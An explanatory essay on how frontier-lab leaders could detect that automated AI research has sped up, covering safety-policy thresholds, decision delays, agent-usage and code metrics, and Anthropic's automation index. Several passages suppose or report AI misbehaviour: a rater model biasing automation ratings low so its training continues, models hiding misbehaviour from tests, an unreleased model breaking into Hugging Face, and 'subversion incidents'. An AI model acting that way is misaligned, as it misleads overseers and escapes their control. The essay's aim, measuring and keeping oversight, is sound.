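# How the leaders of an AI lab learn that automated research has sped up

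## What leaders need to know, and when

In automated AI research, AI agents do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems, from choosing an idea to training the finished model. Most of it happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs give new models to their own researchers, often before the public can use them, and the researchers use those models to build the next ones. Leaders at several labs have said that they would slow down or stop if this made AI improve faster than they could handle safely. They can keep that promise only if they learn in time that this is happening.

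### What the work consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. She writes code to train two small models, one on each mix, runs it on a cluster of specialised chips, watches for crashes, compares the scores and decides whether to run a larger test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) splits AI research into much the same stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, sorts the tasks by job instead. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get chips. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

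An AI agent is a model with tools. It can read files, write and run code, check the results and try again, for hours, without anyone typing each step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on the company's use of its model Claude, describes an engineering example. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the cluster, and Claude changed one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two to three days of work, but Claude took about two hours.

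Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also sells the model it is describing, so its examples are probably among the better ones. Even so, they show that in early 2026 agents could do most of the steps of research, while people still decided which problems were worth working on.

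### Why speed could be a reason to halt

Human checks on a lab's models take time. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, and they call the difference between the oversight a lab needs and what it achieves the "oversight gap". Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight while making it harder to achieve. Agents produce more code and experiments to review, and if each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to train one carries more risk. Meanwhile, researchers who no longer write the code lose the close knowledge that lets them spot errors in it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

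Safety research may also lag behind other research. An agent improves quickly at whatever has a clear score, and safety is hard to score, partly because a model that hides its misbehaviour looks the same on a test as one that behaves. People outside the lab may fall behind too, especially legislatures and standards bodies, which move more slowly than software teams. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search widely used software and found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the defenders' problem changed from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough.

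In the worst case, the acceleration compounds. Better models do better research, which produces better models, until AI systems design their own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Toner and colleagues found broad agreement at their workshop that a runaway version is possible, but very little on how likely it is. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

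There are serious arguments on the other side. Unlike human researchers, agents log everything they do, and they can review code as well as write it. By Anthropic's estimate, automated code review would have found roughly one in three of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. A lab that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a joint one, and says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that slower progress could delay cures and reduce growth. It proposes moving chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading existing models more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does now under that plan.

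The two sides disagree mostly about whether the capacity to check grows as fast as the amount there is to check. It might at a modest pace, but that looks much less likely at five times the pace. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the principle as moving as quickly as confidence in safety allows. To follow that principle, a lab needs to know how fast it is moving.

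### Three quantities that come apart

People who ask whether automated research has "taken off" may have any of three quantities in mind.

The automation level is how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, rates it from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human in the loop. The productivity gain is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The speed-up is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so 2x means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did then.

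A hypothetical lab has twenty researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Each researcher prepares five experiments a month by hand, just enough to use all the chips, and about ten of the 100 experiments yield an improvement that goes into the next model. Agents then take over 80% of the tasks involved in preparing an experiment, and each researcher now prepares twenty a month, a productivity gain of 4x. But the chips can still run only 100. The researchers pick the most promising 100 of their 400 candidates, and since they were already good at picking, they get eleven improvements a month instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.1x.

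Computer scientists call the general form of this Amdahl's law. If one step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding takes half the time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only make the process twice as fast.

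Leaders could also miss a real speedup. Suppose the agents in the imaginary lab wrote no code but were better than people at choosing experiments, so that 20 of the 100 succeeded. Models would then improve twice as fast, even though the lab ran no more experiments than before and every chart of code output stayed flat.

### The thresholds in writing

Each of the three companies has published a safety policy with thresholds for automated research. A threshold is a level of capability or speed-up at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The thresholds are not all based on the same quantity.

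| Company and text | How much AI can do | Output per researcher | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | none | Double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Critical": a superhuman research-scientist agent | "High": as if every researcher had gained a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
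| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | none | Progress well above historical rates because of AI |

Anthropic's pace test is the most detailed. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling of progress relative to both the rate it would have expected and the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic (2026) reworded the rule in April 2026 to clarify that it means doubled progress, because readers could take the earlier text to mean doubled researcher productivity.

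On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, that doubling of the pace of progress requires algorithmic research to go three times as fast if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. In the illustration's baseline year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which multiplies to a 9x "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 81x, and a lab moving at double pace gets there in one. If computing power still only triples in that year, since agents cannot build data centres the way they can write code, algorithms have to supply the other 27x, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

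In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress held steady only because agents were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as good ideas becoming harder to find. The lab would then be moving far faster than it could without AI, but Anthropic reasoned that the two forces might go on cancelling out. This choice is defensible, but it means that a lab could come to depend almost wholly on automated research without triggering the pace test. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has nonetheless told investors that it "has met" the threshold, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item that relays another organisation's reading of the share-offering documents.

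On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place a model at the Critical level for the first time, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. The self-improvement levels of April 2025 still apply unless the rewrite has since replaced them.

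Those levels include two routes to Critical, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is the superhuman research agent, which would appear before the pace of progress changed. The run of faster generations is the lagging indicator because it would appear only after the pace had changed. OpenAI's example is a jump like that from its model o1 to its successor o3 in about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months.

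If "sustained" for "several months" means three months, a lab that reaches five times its 2024 pace on 1 January cannot meet the condition before 1 April. By then it has built about three new generations and made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Better instruments would not shorten the wait, because it is part of the definition. OpenAI had a reason to include it, because one quick generation might come from a new data centre or a lucky training method, and a company that stopped for every such jump would soon stop taking its own warnings seriously.

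Anthropic's rule has no waiting period of this kind. The word "expect" in it lets the company act on a forecast before the doubling shows up in any record. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a record, and some of the people disputing it will badly want to keep going. Google DeepMind specifies neither a multiple nor a period, so the company has to decide how much acceleration is enough and how long it has to last.

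### Who can order a halt, and when they would know

Crossing a threshold does not by itself halt development at Anthropic. The company promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match them. Outside those situations, Anthropic may still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 text commits the company to halting further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

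Very few people make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects them, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind sends such questions to internal councils.

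None of these people runs the measurements. Between a change in the pace of research and an order to stop, three delays can build up. The detection delay lasts from the real change until the data can show it. The reporting delay lasts from that point until those who can order a halt have heard. The decision delay lasts from then until they act. Together they make up the total delay. With invented dates:

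| Date | Event | Delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The lab's rate of progress doubles | |
| 1 July | Enough new models have test scores for the change to stand out from noise | Detection: four months |
| 1 August | Analysts brief the chief executive and the safety officer | Reporting: one month |
| 15 August | The two order a halt | Decision: two weeks |

The total delay is five and a half months, during which a lab working at double pace makes as much progress as it used to make in eleven. Requiring the speedup to be "sustained" lengthens the first delay even if no one makes a mistake.

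Carrying out an order to stop adds almost no delay. In November 2026 OpenAI described a mechanism that stops its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Leaders are not always slow to decide, either. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, though a pause on release does not by itself halt research inside the lab.

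OpenAI's August pause came after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that another model might have dangerous hacking skills. Unlike a break-in, a doubling in the pace of research has no specific date and no victim to report it. The first people to sense it will probably be researchers whose experiments have started to work more often. If one of them mentions it informally to the chief executive in April, leaders can start deciding before the data are in, and the three delays overlap. If nobody does, each delay starts only when the previous one ends.

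## Counting code, agents and automated tasks

A frontier lab's computers log agent sessions, code changes and experiments run on its chips, so an analyst can chart a week's research activity as soon as the week ends. The test scores that would confirm a change in the pace of progress take months to accumulate. Activity is not a reliable substitute for them because it can multiply while progress barely changes, as it did in the imaginary lab that prepared 400 experiments a month but had chips for only 100.

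### Agent hours and agent spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the ratio equals 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, a figure given in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its job. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'.

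Agents' running time changes as soon as people change how they work, so it is about the earliest signal a lab has. But an agent that retries a broken command all night adds as many hours as one that spends the night tracking down a serious bug. If a researcher splits one job among five subagents that partly repeat each other's work, the hours go up without improving the result. A better model could reduce running time by finishing in one hour what its predecessor did in three.

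OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and its researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Inference means running a trained model, and OpenAI values it at the prices outside customers pay. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. That almost certainly refers to the text the agents generate, since nobody claims that OpenAI's researchers were getting 124 times as much research done.

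Spending continued to rise in October. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. In September they were $1,500 and $11,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. But spending depends on price as well as use. If researchers switch to a new model that costs three times as much per word and otherwise work as before, their spending triples.

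Small differences in definition also make these numbers hard to compare, even within one company. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October, 11 times the figure for May. The August figure of 3.1 was per workday of human labour. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per workday, so the rise since August may be larger than it looks.

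Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This doesn't show that Anthropic was twice as automated as OpenAI, because Anthropic's ratio covers interactive agents and the company's employees, while OpenAI's covers agents and staff in its research organisation.

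These counts do give leaders a fair idea of how much work needs checking. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Nobody can follow sixteen agents closely, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow.

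### Code and experiments

As of May 2026, Anthropic reports, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, meaning code that it accepted into its shared codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Output per person rose as well. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The introduction to the same essay compares with 2021–2025 instead. The two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple, because output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.)

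A multiple calculated from AI's share of code can overstate the gain in productivity. If people write as much code as before, an 80% share means five times as much code in total, and a 90% share means ten times as much. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one author guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

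An example that Anthropic presents as good news supports the argument. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but the company had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on them. It presumably valued the result at less than four years of an engineer's time, although a count of code would include all the work.

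Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. It still takes the number as a sign of acceleration, because the company doesn't reward people for how many lines they write. That's a fair defence of the figures so far, but it would weaken if a high count could trigger a halt. Engineers who wanted to keep going could then merge fewer and tidier changes without doing less research.

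The share of code written by AI is also limited as a warning signal because it can't go above 100%. It rose early, from almost nothing to 80% in about fifteen months. A further rise to 96% would add only 16 points to the chart, but it would cut the share written by people to a fifth of its size, which might be a bigger change for the lab than any before it.

The number of experiments should track progress more closely. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI says its computing power also grew significantly over the period, and a researcher with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments without an agent. Dividing experiments by chip-hours would help a little to separate the effect of agents from that of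 computing power, but comparing teams with similar chip budgets that adopted agents at different times would help more.

One of OpenAI's indicators is how often researchers ask other teams for technical help. The number of posts per day in an internal channel for these requests has fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance decline during 2026, and one has stopped holding them. The indicator is probably hard to distort, since nobody tries to maximise or minimise attendance at office hours. The drop is therefore decent evidence that agents have removed one obstacle, but weak evidence of how much that obstacle had been slowing the lab.

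### Which tasks the agents finish

A lab can also check whether agents complete the jobs that researchers give them. At OpenAI, an AI classifier reads agent sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several lengths of task. Still, in the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

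In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can handle clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person days. These claims are compatible only because the definition allows for human direction. It doesn't limit how much, so a system could meet it whether it needs one correction a day or twenty.

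The November edition counts tasks that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

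Success rates can change within weeks of a new model's arrival, and they are closer to measuring real research than hours or dollars are. But OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. By its figures, monitoring jobs succeed 79% of the time and jobs writing code for finished models succeed 25% of the time. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned from experience and made four-fifths of the jobs monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% with the same model.

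The success rate can also understate progress, which is more worrying for leaders who want early warning. As agents improve, researchers give them harder jobs, which lowers the average. The rate could stay flat for months while agents take over more of the research. OpenAI limits the problem by grouping tasks by length. It could reduce the problem further by giving each new model the same fixed set of old tasks, though that set would gradually stop resembling the work people do.

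The classifier also leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. A crashed job has a clear outcome, but whether an experiment was worth running may not be clear for months, if ever. The remaining tasks are therefore probably more routine, and the rate is least informative about choosing what to try next, where an improvement could matter most.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well models choose the next step in research. In real sessions from early 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and later recovered. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.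 Because Anthropic picked moments where people had gone wrong, a score of 51% does not mean that a model chooses as well as researchers in general. The trend is more informative, since every model was tested on the same 129 moments. If models became good at choosing experiments, a test like this could show it before the next generation of models finished training.

OpenAI looks at planning by sorting the text its agents generate into the six phases of AI research that Epoch AI distinguishes: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating results. All six grew between January and August, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents made every decision in the lab, because decisions take far fewer words than code. The instruction "run the third experiment and drop the other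 two" is nine words long, while the code to run that experiment takes thousands.

### Why a faster step is not a faster lab

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier for the case of coding, connects these counts to the speed of the whole process. With *p* as the share of the work that agents accelerate and *s* as the factor:

gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents speed up 80% of a round of research tenfold, the rest still takes 0.2 of the old time and the accelerated part takes 0.08. The round takes 0.28 of its former time, a speedup of about 3.6x. If agents were infinitely fast, the 0.2 would remain and the speedup would be 5x.

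After the tenfold acceleration, the work that agents can't do takes up 71% of the round, up from 20%. Making the agents twice as fast again would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6x to 4.2x. Extending them from 80% of the work to 90%, without making them faster, would raise it to 5.3x. So leaders learn more from hearing that agents have taken over a new kind of task than that they got faster at an old one. OpenAI similarly cautions that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Anthropic described its own bottleneck in code review as a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

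The 80% in this calculation is a share of the time the work used to take, but Anthropic's 80% is a share of code. If coding filled half of a researcher's week, and agents now do 80% of the coding ten times as fast, then *p* is 0.4 and the gain is about 1.6x.

A similar argument helps in reading Anthropic's 8x. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote a post about that figure, giving his own opinion and noting that colleagues disagree. The post considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, and a reader spelled out the arithmetic. If a researcher used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of research needs fixed amounts of both, then even instant coding would let them do only twice as much research, which needs only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either they now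 write a lot of code that they would once have done without, or agents have sped up the other work too. Both are probably true to some extent, but the count of code doesn't show how much each contributed.

Limits on chips can reduce the result further. If agents let a lab prepare 3.6 times as many experiments while its stock of chips grows by half, the lab can run only about 1.5 times as many experiments of the same size, and the rest have to wait. The agents also take up chips that could otherwise train test models.

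There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these ceilings. First, agents can loosen the limit set by chips. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A lab's main training code has already had far more attention than the starting code in a small test, so a 52-fold speedup there is unlikely. But cutting even a fifth of the computing that each experiment needs would make room for a quarter more experiments.

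Second, the limit on the speedup rises as agents learn the remaining tasks. It is 5x while agents can't do 20% of the work, and 20x when they can't do 5%. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to argue that automated research must stay slow has to explain why agents will remain unable to do the last tasks, and for how long.

Outside evidence so far suggests a substantial gain, but one much smaller than the increase in activity counts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3x to 3x. The blogger Zvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

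### Anthropic's automation index

The share of work that agents take over matters enough that a lab would like to measure it directly. Anthropic published a first attempt, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and describes it as a prototype.

Anthropic samples tasks from records of its staff's work, including Slack messages and other internal documents. It then arranges the tasks in a tree, with broad kinds of work branching into narrower ones. Epoch AI's published list of research tasks is one such tree, with six categories divided into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt that may have missed some tasks or described them wrongly.

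Claude then uses Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 to AL5, to rate how far AI has automated each task. At AL0, AI has no involvement. AL1 and AL2 lie between that and AL3, where AI collaborates, doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would notice a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person. The index is the share of the work at each level.

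The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The rise in research led by Claude may reflect a large change at the company, but a much smaller change could produce the same numbers.

Suppose a lab has 100 equally large tasks, and a rater scores a task AL4 when the agent does at least 80% of it without help.

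| Tasks | Agent's part in February | Agent's part in August | Rating in February | Rating in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 82% | AL3 | AL4 |
| 65 | 60% | 62% | AL3 | AL3 |
| 9 | 20% | 20% | below AL3 | below AL3 |

The share at AL4 goes from zero to 26%, but the agents' part in the work as a whole only goes from 61% to 63%, and people do about 6% less work than before. If agents then improved from 62% to 78% on the 65 middle tasks the following year, people would have much less left to do, but the share at AL4 would not change. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's tasks really were clustered just below the AL4 threshold in February. A lab could settle the question by recording human minutes per task alongside the ratings, because minutes would show changes in human work whether or not a task crossed a threshold.

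New kinds of work can also raise the share. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected to measuring the fraction of work that AIs do, because having AIs changes what work a company does. Suppose that people keep doing the same 100 tasks, and agents do 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, like the 800 fixes at Anthropic. The agents now lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over any task from a person. A tree with fixed weights for each kind of work would reduce this effect, but it would also miss real changes in what research consists of.

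The rater is another possible source of error. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, and the lack of any standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The most ordinary danger is a shared blind spot. If Claude can't see a certain kind of mistake when it writes code, it will probably also miss it when it reads the record of that work, and will credit the agent with a task that a person later had to repair. Even a modest error rate matters because so many tasks are at AL3, one level below AL4. If the rater mistook one AL3 task in ten for AL4, it would report an AL4 share of 26% when the true share was about 19%.

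But a constant error of that kind could not explain the rise. If at least half of the work in February was at AL3, misrating a tenth of it as AL4 would have put the AL4 share at 5% or more, and Anthropic found less than 1%. A change in the rater between the two dates would be harder to rule out. If a lab switches to a newer rating model that applies "leads" more loosely, the index jumps even though the work is the same. The lab can correct for this by having the new model rate the old sample again and publishing both results.

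Claude could also deliberately bias the index. It produces the ratings, and the index exists partly to tell people when they should slow Claude's developers down, so a model that wanted its training to continue would have a reason to give low ratings. Nobody has reported this here, and the steep rise is evidence against it. Still, a number that might one day support a decision to halt should not depend only on the system that the halt would affect. People could rate a random part of the sample without seeing Claude's ratings, and another company's model could rate it too. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other labs to be able to reproduce the index and outsiders to validate it.

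The index is slower than the raw counts. Anthropic published the August figure in mid-September, and although its leaders could have seen it earlier, somebody first had to do the work, leave a record of it and have the record rated. A capable new model would not move the index until staff learned to use it. But the index covers more than coding, and it moves when agents take over a new part of the job, which Amdahl's law suggests is the change to look for.

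### Fourteen metrics in combination

Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026, before either company had published the figures above. The metrics track how far automation has gone and how it affects oversight and the pace of AI progress. Several track more than one of these.

| What they track | Metrics include | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials that compare people and AI; staff surveys; AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; headcount; distribution of computing; capital share; lists of agents' permissions | Headcount, computing and capital share are fairly easy; researchers' time takes more work |
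| Pace of progress, including safety research compared with the rest | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials that compare people and AI; staff surveys; headcount | Tests and surveys are easiest; trials take far more effort |
| Oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of agents' permissions; subversion incidents; reviews of how well past oversight worked | The first three are the easiest to start with; the reviews are the hardest |

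The trials assign conditions at random so that better researchers aren't systematically given better tools, which would skew the results. Capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things like chips rather than salaries. It should rise if a lab replaces people with agents, but also if chips get more expensive. Permission lists show what agents may do. Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system worked against the people or controls overseeing it.

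Some metrics would also change earlier than others. Chan and colleagues treat the tests and trials as leading indicators, because a model must be able to do research before it can take research over. Leaders can therefore get a warning from a test before anyone in the lab has changed how they work. The warning can be a false alarm, since a model that does well on a tidy test may struggle with a lab's half-documented code. Headcount and capital share reflect changes that have already happened, and may lag further because companies hire and budget months ahead.

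OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures already cover part of this list. Anthropic reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% where AI drove the research. The allocation of computing can change quickly. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the model it suspected of dangerous hacking skills. In the following week the chips allotted to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in the allotment to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who watched only the Astra chart would have thought that much of the lab's research had stopped.

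This is a small example of why Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. No metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but each can make up for weaknesses in another. They give the example of a lab where AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work. The first trend alone might mean that the systems had earned more trust, and the second alone might mean that reviewers had got better at finding defects. Together they suggest that the lab is trusting its systems more even though they have become less trustworthy.

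If code per engineer rises eightfold, but the number of experiments grows only as fast as the supply of chips and the share that yield an improvement stays flat, then agents have probably made researchers' lives easier without making models improve much faster. If that share doubles while chips and headcount grow as usual, leaders should worry even if code per engineer is flat. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's headline figures covers this share. It is hard to measure because someone has to judge what counts as an improvement, and the answer may not be clear until the lab trains its next large model.

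Toner and colleagues warn that new data on automation may not resolve disagreements among experts, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose a lab's automation index has doubled but its models are still improving at the usual rate. An analyst who believes that chips limit progress will say she expected this. Her colleague, who believes that a few remaining human tasks are the limit, will look at the same data and advise the chief executive to get ready to stop.

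## Asking researchers how much faster they work

When two analysts draw opposite conclusions from the same chart, a chief executive can ask the researchers whether their work is going faster. Researchers may notice a change before it appears in any chart, and a poll in the company's chat takes a day. By February 2026 Anthropic was relying on such answers for its main judgement about automated research, because most of its tests were no longer conclusive.

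A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. Suppose a lab writes ten engineering problems that any competent researcher can solve. A model that solves only two clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that solves all ten may or may not be able to, because the job may require much that the problems don't test. Evaluators call a test saturated when a model does that well on it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

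An earlier model had already caused the same problem. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted a critic of one of Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The critic pointed out that all the tests of AI research were close to saturation, while heavy users of the model estimated their own productivity gain at a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. One participant didn't believe the users, citing METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

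### Belief against the clock

That finding comes from a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average.

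Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three. In METR's trial, the developers defined each job before the flip, so only the time it took was left to compare. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

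The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, but the developers would estimate about 80. Experts' forecasts were further off, with those in economics predicting a 39% saving and those in machine learning 38%.

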